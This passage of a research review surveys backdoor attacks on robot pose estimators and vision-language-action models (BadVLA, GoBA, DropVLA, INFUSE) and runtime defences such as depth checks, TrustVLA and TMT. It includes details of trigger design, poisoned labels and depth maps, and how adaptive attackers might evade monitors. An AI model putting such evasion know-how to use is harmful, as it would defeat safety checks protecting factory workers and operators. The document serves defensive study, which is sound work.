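An overlap limit designed for another purpose may be far too loose for a security check. *Back to the Feature* (2026) describes a pose estimator that discards a candidate pose if its rendered outline has an IoU below 0.2 with the segmented object. That limit is reasonable for removing very poor candidates before a finer comparison, but it would accept the 5 cm part at any claimed distance up to about 134 cm, if the part is square and the outlines share a centre.

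### When the attacker also changes the depth maps

An attacker who can alter the training depth maps, as in *6DAttack*, could get a false pose label past the depth check. For example, if the label places a part 10 cm too far away, the attacker could add 10 cm to the part's measured depth so that the two match.

The colour image might still reveal the change. A 20 cm bracket one metre from the camera is 120 pixels wide, but at 1.1 metres it should be only 109. An attacker would have to shrink the bracket in the colour image too, or settle for a shift as small as the 3 cm one above.

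Another option is to test whether the depth came from a sensor. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (Kawachi and Matsuura, 2026) studies a system that recognises places from colour and depth images, and an attacker who generates false depth from ordinary photographs. A classifier that checks the geometry between two views separated forged from real depth with a ROC-AUC of 0.997–0.999 when the attacker only had an estimate of the camera's parameters. Detection fell to near chance when the forgery used the true 3D coordinates of every valid keypoint. Someone altering a public pose dataset usually has its camera parameters and 3D models, so the near-chance result may be the more relevant one.

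A factory that records its own training data can keep the original depth files and compare them with what the annotators return, which is not possible with a downloaded dataset.

### Checking live outputs

The attacker's position is weaker once the robot is running. A sticker or banana beside the bracket changes the colour image and adds some depth points, but it does not change the depth measured on the bracket. If the backdoor makes the estimator report a false pose, the raw depth image still shows where the bracket is, unless the trigger covers the bracket, a reflective material disturbs the sensor, or the attacker can alter the depth data inside the robot's software.

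For each pick, the robot would render the bracket at the estimated pose, compare the result with the raw depth from the same moment, and calculate the share of pixels whose depths agree to within, say, 1 cm. The robot would not move if this share fell below a limit, which the defender could set using trigger-free picks, as with STRIP.

Pose estimators have used similar comparisons for years, but mainly to choose between candidate poses. *OSOP* (2022) ranks candidates by how well the rendered depth fits the observed depth. *ZePHyR* (2021) trains a network to score differences in colour and geometry at points on the model. *Real-Time RGB-D Camera Pose Estimation in Novel Scenes using a Relocalisation Cascade* (2018) does the same for the camera's pose by comparing live depth with a rendering of the whole scene.

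Ranking candidate poses alone offers little protection. If a backdoor moves every candidate 4 cm to the left, the best of them is still wrong. A defender also needs a fixed limit below which the robot rejects even the top candidate. This limit is harder to set for a learned score. *FoundationPose* (2023) compares candidates with one another partly because absolute scores can be difficult to learn. A scoring network can also be backdoored. Subtracting two depth images involves no trained weights and gives an error in centimetres.

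The evidence must also be independent of the suspect model. When *OSOP* has no depth image, it compares the rendered object with point matches that its own network predicted. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) warns about this problem in 3D reconstruction, where a geometric check on a model's own matches can confirm a nonexistent scene that the model produced.

### Keypoints that agree with each other

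*Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (Robin Chan, 2026) tested several such checks on ordinary errors. The basic version measures the distances between predicted keypoints, the keypoints' confidence, and the gap between each keypoint and where the PnP pose would put it. A simple classifier combines these into a probability that the rotation is wrong. On LINEMOD Occluded, which has 1,214 images of partly hidden objects, the classifier's average ROC-AUC was 0.83 for errors above 5 degrees and 0.905 for errors above 10 degrees, compared with 0.66 and 0.80 for the keypoint network's own confidence.

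The fuller version also renders the object and compares its outline with one from the Segment Anything Model. This step added almost nothing to accuracy and raised the time per image from 374 to 1,220 milliseconds, so Robin Chan recommends leaving it out.

That advice could be wrong for backdoors. Natural errors tend to scatter the keypoints, which makes them inconsistent with the object's shape. A backdoor that moves every keypoint 24 pixels to the left leaves their spacing intact, so PnP still finds a pose that fits them almost perfectly. Running the keypoint network on the rendered object would not help either, because the render shows the object at the false pose and the network would find the keypoints there. Only the outline comparison uses independent evidence of where the object is. These predictions are based on how the method works; its tests included no triggers and did not measure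 position errors.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single estimate with a set of possible values guaranteed to contain the true value with a chosen probability.

Their method needs a calibration set of n images with known poses. For each keypoint, the network outputs a heatmap whose highest value p lies at pixel q. If the true location is y, the keypoint's error score is p·‖y − q‖, and each image receives the score of its worst keypoint. To allow a failure rate ε, the method takes the ⌊(n + 1)ε⌋-th largest score, α. With 200 images and ε = 0.1, that is the 20th largest. On a new image, it draws a circle of radius α/p around each predicted keypoint. All poses whose keypoints fall inside these circles form the set, and

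1 − ε ≤ P(the set contains the true pose)

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. On LINEMOD Occluded, where this assumption is reasonable, the sets contained the true pose about as often as guaranteed. But the sets can be too large to be useful, with rotation error bounds as loose as 180 degrees. Calculating the bounds also takes about 8 seconds, longer than the bracket robot has for a pick.

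A trigger breaks the assumption if no calibration image contains one. The network may then be confidently wrong, and high confidence makes the circles smaller. For example, with α = 2 and p = 0.2, the radius is 10 pixels. If the backdoor moves a predicted keypoint by 24 pixels, the true location is well outside the circle.

Adding triggered images to the calibration set would not necessarily help, because the guarantee holds only on average over all images. If one image in twenty contained the trigger, the method could miss the true pose in every triggered image and still cover it 90% of the time overall. Both points are inferences from the theorem, since Yang and Pavone did not test backdoors.

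### A certificate that depends on the depth data

Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, offer a guarantee that should hold up better. Their estimator, C-3PO, works on the depth points of a single object and issues two certificates. The first requires every measured point to lie close to the object's 3D model at the estimated pose:

maxᵢ minⱼ ‖Xᵢ − X̂ⱼ‖ < ε_oc

where the Xᵢ are the measured points and the X̂ⱼ are points on the placed model. The second requires enough of the object to be visible to determine its pose. For a mug, some keypoints on the handle must lie close to measured points, because without the handle the mug looks the same from many sides.

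If both certificates hold, every point on the model's surface at the estimated pose is within ζ of its surface at the true pose, and vice versa, for any ζ > ε_oc + ε_w, where ε_w is the largest possible depth measurement error. With ε_oc = 1 cm and ε_w = 0.5 cm, a pose that moved the bracket's surface by 4 cm could not receive both certificates, provided the theorem's assumptions hold.

Those assumptions concern the depth measurements, the 3D model and the choice of keypoints, not how the network arrived at the pose, so a backdoor in the network would not invalidate the guarantee. This follows from the theorem, but Talak and colleagues did not test it with a trigger.

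The assumptions can still fail in practice. Shiny metal can produce depth errors larger than any reasonable ε_w. Talak and colleagues choose the keypoint sets for the second certificate by hand, without proving that the sets meet the theorem's definition. The bracket's points must also first be segmented from the rest of the scene. If the segmentation includes part of the banana, the first certificate fails and the robot stops, which is safe. But if a backdoored segmentation network selects a neighbouring bracket, C-3PO may issue a valid certificate for the wrong bracket.

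The robot would also stop often, because on three difficult objects only 32% of outputs for a cap, 22% for a mug and 42% for a cracker box had both certificates. All the certified poses were within the error limit, compared with 68–78% of poses overall. The percentages imply 50 scans per object, so this result is based on only 48 certified poses.

C-3PO might even recover the right pose, because it adjusts the keypoints to fit the model to the measured points before issuing the certificates. Talak and colleagues tested this on a chair by displacing most keypoints at random. With the adjustment, more than 90% of outputs passed the first certificate even when the displacements approached half the chair's diameter, whereas without it none passed once they reached a fifth. If a backdoor shifts the keypoints of a 20 cm bracket by 4 cm, a fifth of its size, the error therefore seems correctable.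 But the result may not carry over, because random displacements partly cancel out, while a backdoor moves every keypoint the same way.

### Symmetry, occlusion and missing models

No geometric check can distinguish poses that look identical. This is harmless for a plain cylinder, because turning it about its axis makes no difference to the gripper. The guarantee of Talak and colleagues handles such objects without special rules, since it compares surfaces rather than angles. Nearly symmetric parts are more dangerous. If the two ends of a bracket differ only by a small screw hole, an attacker could choose a false pose that is half a turn from the true one. The depth images would match almost everywhere, and the robot would install the bracket backwards.

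When another part lies on top of the bracket, the camera measures a surface nearer than the rendered one, so a practical check has to allow some negative values of δ. But a pose that is 10 cm too far away also produces negative values, across the whole part, and a check that treats every such pixel as occlusion would accept it. The defender can avoid this by requiring a minimum share of the model to match the measured surface, though the check will then reject some heavily covered parts.

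The check also needs an accurate 3D model. A factory usually has one for its own parts, but a robot that sorts fruit does not have a model of each apple. Without a model, the main alternative is to check several views against each other.

### Second views and second opinions

A second camera can make up for the lack of depth data. The 3 cm distance error is nearly invisible from the front, but if the second camera views the 5 cm part from the side, also at 60 cm, the error appears as a sideways shift of 30 pixels. The defender only has to project the claimed pose into the second image and compare outlines, without rerunning the pose estimator.

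Running the same estimator on both views is a less reliable check. *Active 6D Multi-Object Pose Estimation in Cluttered Scenarios with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that groups candidate poses from several viewpoints and keeps the best-scoring one in each group. The views would disagree if a backdoor shifted the estimated pose along the camera's axes, but a shift along the object's own axes would give the same false position in every view.

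*GhostSplat* proves that, in 3D reconstruction, a defence that only replaces the output with the nearest consistent scene leaves a consistent malicious scene unchanged. Colour agreement between views can also mislead without any backdoor. *Geometric Collapse* (2026) found that, in driving scenes with artificially scrambled edges, one depth model's colour error between views fell while its depths became less consistent.

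Comparing successive frames would reveal a sudden 4 cm jump in the estimated pose when someone puts the sticker on the bin, but it would miss a sticker that was there before the robot started. A second estimator helps only if it does not share the backdoor, because two networks trained on the same poisoned dataset could easily output the same false pose.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested a geometric check on a backdoored pose estimator. Guo and colleagues released their code, and two of their three models could be tested on data with known 3D models, so the experiment would not be hard to set up.

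A good starting point would be DenseFusion and the cracker box, an object also used in the C-3PO tests. To test label screening, researchers would poison the training set with labels shifted by 1, 2, 5 and 10 cm, towards the camera and sideways. They would then measure how many false labels the check finds at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean labels, and repeat the test with depth maps altered to match the false labels.

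For live outputs, they would place a real trigger beside the box and use an unpoisoned model as a control. They would record how often the check misses a false pose and how often it stops the robot needlessly. The hardest case would be an attacker who knows how the check works and picks a near-symmetric turn or a shift just below the limit. The check would still cap the size of the error, but whether a robot can tolerate the remaining centimetre depends on the part and the gripper.

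## Runtime defences for robots that map images directly to actions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into movements. It does not output a pose, so a defender cannot use geometric checks, which need one. The defender can still look for a trigger in the image, or for its effects inside the network, while the robot is working.

### Seven numbers and no pose

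Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who compare attacks on VLA models in *AttackVLA*, write the output for a robot arm as

(ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, G)

The first three numbers move the hand, the next three turn it, and G opens or closes the gripper. If the bracket robot used such a model, one output might move the hand two centimetres to the left with the gripper open. A defender cannot tell from this output where the model located the bracket, so there is no position estimate to compare with the depth image.

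A query is one call to the model, and many models return several steps per query. A run is one complete attempt at a task and can include hundreds of steps. A run can be harmful even if every step in it looks normal. For example, the bracket robot has to open its gripper above the conveyor, but opening it above the floor drops the part.

Such a run can also stay within the arm's physical limits, so the usual monitors for joints, torque and collisions do not flag it. Zhang and colleagues discuss another kind of monitor that learns what normal runs look like in a network's internal features and flags unusual ones. They expect this monitor to miss a trigger that blends in with ordinary scenes.

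Three attacks serve as the main test cases for VLA defences:

- BadVLA makes the robot fail at its task, in whatever way. Its trigger can be a white patch in the image.
- GoBA gives the robot a different goal. In one demonstration the instruction was to put a carrot in a pot, but with an eggplant in view the arm picked up a knife.
- DropVLA opens the gripper at the wrong moment. Its trigger combines a red dot in the image with the word "carefully" in the instruction.

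*TMT* (2026), which describes a detector for such backdoors, also tests five general anomaly and failure detectors on tasks they had not been trained on. One separated BadVLA runs from clean runs perfectly, but on GoBA the five had ROC-AUCs from 0.138 to 0.626. Values far below 0.5 mean that a detector tended to rate clean runs as more suspicious than triggered ones, apparently because a robot smoothly picking up the wrong object looks more normal to it than one correctly doing an unfamiliar task.

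### Compression, blur and noise

The runtime defence that needs the least computation is to degrade every camera image slightly to try to destroy the trigger. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tested heavy JPEG compression and, separately, random noise on models backdoored by BadVLA and by INFUSE, the attack whose backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning. With either defence, the robot still failed every triggered run.

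Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured their own attack more strictly, by the share of triggered runs in which the robot completes the attacker's task, such as putting a particular object on a plate. Milder compression lowered this share from 86.4% to 75.2%, and blur lowered it to 72.6%. Success at the normal task without a trigger also fell, from 95.2% to 92.4% and 91.0% respectively, so part of the drop is probably because the filters make the robot worse at tasks in general. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the robot completed the user's task with the trigger in view and a filter in place, so the lower shares are not evidence that filtering restores normal behaviour.

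Image filters also cannot remove a trigger in the instruction. Li and colleagues built an attack that uses an object in the scene and a word in the instruction as triggers. Across three VLA models, the word alone made the robot carry out the attacker's action sequence in 66.68% of triggered runs on average, compared with 46.21% for the object alone.

With both triggers, the attack on OpenVLA succeeded in 75.35% of runs. Adding noise to the images did not change this rate, and asking a separate language model to screen the instructions reduced it to 54.67%. Putting a protective sentence before every instruction reduced the rate to zero, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks. A factory robot that receives only a few fixed instructions could refuse any other wording, although Li and colleagues do not test this.

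### Masking the area around the task

Zhang and colleagues' defence alters only the part of the image that the robot should not need. It uses trigger-free demonstrations to separate the objects involved in the task from the rest of the workspace. While the robot is running, the defence monitors the policy's attention, which measures how heavily the network weights each part of the image. If attention concentrates on a region not involved in the task, the defence removes those pixels before the policy computes its next movement.

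On the screw-sorting task with the trigger present, the robot completed all five runs with this defence and none with fine-tuning. The difference is large, but five runs are weak evidence of reliability, since a defence that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

Zhang and colleagues also report that one attack in five succeeded against this defence. That figure may come from a different set of runs, or the robot may once have dropped the screw, picked it up again and finished the task. They do not say which.

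The defence had little effect on speed. On the on-board computer, the arm completed 29 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 32 without it, a difference of roughly two seconds per cycle. On the desktop graphics card, it completed one more cycle with the defence than without it, so differences of that size are probably due to chance.

The defence assumes that the trigger lies outside the task area, so it would remove a yellow sticker from the rim of the bin but leave one on the bracket. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an attacker could also put the trigger on the arm. They expect such triggers to be less reliable, because the moving arm often hides them, and suggest using depth data to look for odd patches on surfaces. They have not tested either idea.

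Masking also creates a safety risk that the study does not discuss. The defence could remove a worker's hand reaching into the bin from the image, because the hand is also outside the task. The policy could not then react to the hand, so the robot would need a separate system for detecting people.

### How TrustVLA looks for a trigger

TrustVLA, the defence by Fu and colleagues, needs access to the model's internal features and attention, and some trigger-free runs from the robot's own workplace. It works without advance information about which parts of the image belong to the task.

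OpenVLA divides the camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes. At every layer, TrustVLA passes each token through the model's output layer, which gives a score z_k for each of the V entries in the model's vocabulary. It adds these up as evidence and converts the total into an uncertainty:

E = Σ exp(z_k), u = V / (E + 2V)

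With almost no evidence, u is close to 0.5. If E is eight times V, u is 0.1.

On a clean image, uncertainty varies from patch to patch, because a bracket edge and an empty stretch of bin give the network different amounts to work with. In models with BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors, Fu and colleagues found that a trigger made the uncertainty in late layers almost the same across the image, while the first layer varied more than usual. The defence then works as follows:

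1. It combines several of these measurements into one risk score, R, and raises an alarm if R exceeds a threshold set from clean runs.
2. It compares how much attention each patch receives in the late layers with its average over all layers. The patches with the largest relative increase become starting points for candidate regions of at most 16 patches, or about 6% of the image.
3. It hides each candidate region in turn and recalculates R. A region counts as the likely trigger only if hiding it brings R back below the threshold. If several regions pass, TrustVLA chooses one with a large drop in R for its size.
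4. It fills in the chosen region from its surroundings, which is known as inpainting, and gives the altered image to the model.
5. If no region passes, it switches to a fail-safe mode in which the robot can stop.

For the bracket robot, hiding the sticker should bring R back to normal, while hiding a bracket should not.

The masking test matters because clean models also pay close attention to the objects they handle. In a separate test on BadVLA, the robot completed 74.0% of triggered runs when TrustVLA chose the region by attention alone and 88.4% with the full search.

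The part of R meant to capture uniform uncertainty uses the average and lowest uncertainty, so it responds to how low the values are, not how evenly they are spread. The score can still work, but its success is weaker support for the explanation behind it than it first appears.

### What TrustVLA recovers

Fu and colleagues define ASR as the share of normal success that the robot loses when the trigger appears:

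ASR = (S_no trigger − S_trigger) / S_no trigger

Both success rates are measured with the defence running. The table gives the average ASR over four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 500 clean and 500 triggered runs per group.

| Defence | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |
| Resetting the 20% of modules that differ most from the original model | 99.9% | 60.1% |
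| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

A defence that damaged clean and triggered runs equally would also have a low ASR under this definition, so the success rates matter too. TrustVLA restored task performance as well as suppressing the attack. With TrustVLA running and the trigger present, the robot completed 84.0–97.6% of runs with a BadVLA model and 86.6–97.4% with an INFUSE model, depending on the task group. Without the trigger, TrustVLA lowered success by at most 1.2 percentage points. After fine-pruning, an INFUSE model completed none of 500 clean runs in one task group.

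TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs and all 2,000 triggered INFUSE runs, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. Most of the remaining failures therefore came after detection. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the BadVLA trigger's location, average success under the trigger rose from 90.2% to 96.1%. In a smaller test on the longest tasks, the failures occurred in two cluttered scenes, one with a mug and pudding beside a plate and one where a book had to go into a narrow compartment.

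Avoiding false alarms depends on good calibration. In a test on stored measurements, a threshold based on five clean samples wrongly flagged 17.2% of the clean data, and one based on 40 samples flagged 2.5%. A factory would need clean runs that cover its usual changes in lighting and clutter. Harmless patches seem to be less of a problem. A white patch in the corner and a grey one in the centre caused no alarms in 40 runs, though all the runs used the same task.

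Monitoring added 6–21 milliseconds to a query that already took about 105–115 milliseconds. The region search takes longer but ran on only 3–8% of queries in triggered runs, presumably because TrustVLA reuses a region once it has found one. Dividing the extra time by that share gives roughly 0.4 seconds per search, which is acceptable for picking brackets but might not be for an arm moving fast when the trigger appears.

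The results were weaker on a real robot arm. Fu and colleagues used π0.5, another VLA model, with a BadVLA backdoor and a purple wooden block as the trigger, and ran each task 30 times per condition.

| Model and condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned, no trigger | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 17 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Backdoored, trigger | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
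| Backdoored, trigger, TrustVLA | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

With TrustVLA, the reported attack success rate is 11.76% for the strawberries and 14.29% for the blocks. These figures are measured relative to the backdoored model's own performance, which was already poor on the strawberries. Completing half the runs is much better than completing almost none, but still well short of what an unpoisoned model achieved.

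TrustVLA can repair an image only if the trigger is compact. A banana close to the camera could easily cover more than 6% of the view, and inpainting a sticker on the bracket might erase an edge that the robot needs for its grasp. A colour tint over the whole image has no region to remove. In such cases Fu and colleagues expect the system to detect the problem and stop the robot, but not to recover the task.

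These success rates also do not show how precise the movements are after inpainting. Fu and colleagues prove that, if the altered image produces internal features within a distance η of those from a trigger-free image, and the part of the network that computes actions multiplies differences by at most L, then

‖a_defended − a_clean‖ ≤ L·η

This is the kind of guarantee a robot with continuous outputs needs. But they do not measure L or η, so a factory cannot use the bound to work out whether the gripper will be off by one millimetre or three centimetres. The bound also covers only one step, and errors can build up over a run.

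### How TMT monitors unfamiliar tasks

A VLA model can attempt tasks for which the defender has recorded no clean (trigger-free) runs, and anything new about such a task may look suspicious. TMT, a detector designed for this situation, learns from clean runs of a few tasks and checks each query in two ways.

The token check examines the tokens X that enter the network's main layers. To train it, the defender mixes normal tokens with random noise ε,

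Z = (1 − t)·X + t·ε

for random values of t between 0 and 1, and trains a small network f to predict ε − X from the mixture. The network also receives the average of the previous query's tokens, so it has some context. During monitoring there is no added noise. Because the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then −X, and the suspicion score is

s = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (N·d)

for N tokens of d numbers each. Tokens similar to the training data should have a low score. This depends on f handling only familiar tokens well. If it learned to return any input with a minus sign, it would give every image a score of zero.

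For the layer check, a second small network takes the token features H_ℓ at layer ℓ and predicts how they change by the next layer, H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ. A large error suggests that the model is processing the input unusually. TMT averages the error over the worst-predicted tokens and flags the run if either check's score exceeds its threshold.

The layer check monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers. TMT chooses this pair the first time the token check flags a run on a familiar task and the prediction errors between layers are also unusually large. It selects the pair with the greatest excess error and keeps it for all later runs. Nobody has to confirm that the run was malicious, so a false first alarm could presumably leave TMT monitoring an unhelpful pair.

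Before that first incident, TMT's protection on new tasks depends heavily on the attack. The token check alone caught every BadVLA run on these tasks, but only 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs. On familiar tasks, it caught 95.4% of GoBA runs and all DropVLA runs, so the defender would have a good chance of catching the first incident if the trigger appeared during a familiar task.

### How much TMT catches

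The main experiment used OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, on ten long household tasks in simulation. The detectors were trained on three of the tasks and tested on the others. Judging from the rates, there were 350 triggered and 350 clean runs each for BadVLA and GoBA, and 250 of each for DropVLA. The delay is the average number of queries between the trigger's appearance and the alarm, counting only detected runs.

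| Attack | TMT: triggered runs caught | TMT: clean runs flagged | TMT: delay in queries | TrustVLA: triggered runs caught | TrustVLA: clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 | 18.00% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 73.60% | 0% | 5.68 | 0.40% | 0.40% |

If each pick by the bracket robot counted as one run, a false-alarm rate of 8.57% would stop it about 51 times an hour. A robot that does the same job all day is closer to the easier setting, in which the detector has clean runs of every task. In that setting, TMT caught 95.4% of GoBA runs and all DropVLA runs. It flagged between 0.6% and 1.6% of clean runs across the three attacks, which would stop the bracket robot roughly four to ten times an hour.

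On DropVLA, TMT missed about a quarter of the triggered runs because its threshold was too high, even though its ROC-AUC was 1.000, meaning it ranked practically every triggered run above every clean one. A lower threshold would have caught more of them with hardly any false alarms, but a defender who has only clean runs cannot know that. STRIP, adapted to VLA models, had the same problem on GoBA, where its ROC-AUC was 0.940 but it caught only 4% of triggered runs on new tasks.

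The delay matters most for DropVLA, because the robot may already have dropped a part by the time the alarm sounds. *TMT* reports the delay in queries, not seconds. For GoBA, an alarm within the first query or so would often come before the robot reaches the wrong object.

TrustVLA performed much worse on GoBA than its own paper might suggest. Even with clean runs of every task available, it caught only 18.6% of GoBA runs and flagged 22.2% of clean ones. These results come from a competing team that adapted the method and calls its whole comparison post hoc, so the team may not have fixed all the settings before seeing the results. DropVLA is a hard case for TrustVLA because part of the trigger is in the instruction, but GoBA's trigger is a physical object, which TrustVLA should be able to handle. Fu and colleagues tested only BadVLA and INFUSE, and the pattern of uncertainty they found may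 not extend to backdoors that give the robot a coherent new goal.

TMT also tests its detector against GoBA on a real arm running π0.5. The detector was trained on two pick-and-place tasks and tested on two others, with 30 runs per task. The reported percentages imply 60 clean runs and probably as many triggered ones. TMT caught every triggered run without a false alarm, whereas TrustVLA caught none and flagged 8.33% of clean runs. Even a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean runs on average would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in 60 clean runs.

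This may have been an easy test. RND, a general anomaly detector that used only the robot's own state, such as the position of its arm, also had a perfect score, but in simulation it caught 0.57% of GoBA runs on new tasks. The real arm's triggered movements may have looked very different from its clean ones.

TMT and TrustVLA both look for changes inside the network rather than repeated outputs, so neither requires the attacker's target to be fixed. In principle, they could detect an offset backdoor, such as one that makes the robot reach four centimetres too far left. But both papers test only attacks that cause a gross failure or a change of goal, and a small, steady shift might disturb the internal features much less.

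### Retraining a policy on its own clean actions

A backdoored policy usually still knows how to do its job, and *TMT* includes a repair that exploits this. The researchers make two copies of the policy. They freeze one as the teacher and train the other, the student. The teacher computes its action from a trigger-free image x. The same action then moves the robot in two versions of the scene, one without the trigger and one with it, so that the two stay in step. The student learns from both images by minimising

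‖π_S(x, u) − π_T(x, u)‖² + ‖π_S(x′, u) − π_T(x, u)‖²

where π_S is the student, π_T the teacher, x′ the image with the trigger and u the instruction. The first term preserves normal behaviour. The second trains the student to act as if the trigger were absent.

| Attack | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after | Success without trigger, before | Success without trigger, after |
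|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0.0% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| DropVLA | 0.0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

These rates count completed tasks, so they show that the robot recovered. Fine-tuning on clean data alone is far less effective. When Huang and colleagues tried it against their own backdoor, the robot still completed the attacker's task in 77.4% of triggered runs after 1,000 training steps and 73.4% after 5,000, while its success at normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. The comparison is indirect because the attacks differ, but the result fits the earlier point that training on clean images does not directly train the network to change its response to a trigger.

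However, the defender must have the trigger, or at least a good copy of it. Neither alarm in TMT shows where in the image the trigger is. TrustVLA's masking test could find the region, and a person could then look for the object there, but no one has reported combining the two methods. On a real robot, the defender would also have to repeat the same movements with and without the object, or paste pictures of it into recorded images, which is much harder than running two copies of a simulation.

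The researchers describe these results as preliminary. They do not report whether the repaired policy also ignores a trigger of a different size or colour, or whether a few poisoned demonstrations would bring the backdoor back, as happened with the repaired classifiers that Zhu and colleagues tested. The second question matters more for a policy that people keep updating with new demonstrations.

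### Attackers who know the defence

Fu and colleagues ran a small adaptive test against TrustVLA. They trained two versions of the BadVLA backdoor to look normal to TrustVLA's monitor and ran each 50 times with the trigger and 50 times without. TrustVLA detected all 100 triggered runs and raised no false alarms. The remaining attack success rate was 6.3% for one version and 0% for the other.

That is a good result, but it covers only one group of tasks and two strengths of evasion, and the two versions came from different points in training. DRMGuard's loss also withstood a mild attempt at evasion, but it failed to flag many backdoored gaze models when *SecureGaze* tested a stronger attempt. The attackers in the TrustVLA test tried only to avoid the alarm, not to mislead the search for the trigger region. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the method is robust to attackers who do both.

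*TMT* reports no adaptive test, and Zhang and colleagues only discuss the possibility. Huang and colleagues did not design their attack to evade either monitor. Like GoBA, it uses a physical object to lead the robot through a complete task chosen by the attacker, so the GoBA results are probably the best available guide to how TrustVLA and TMT would perform against it.
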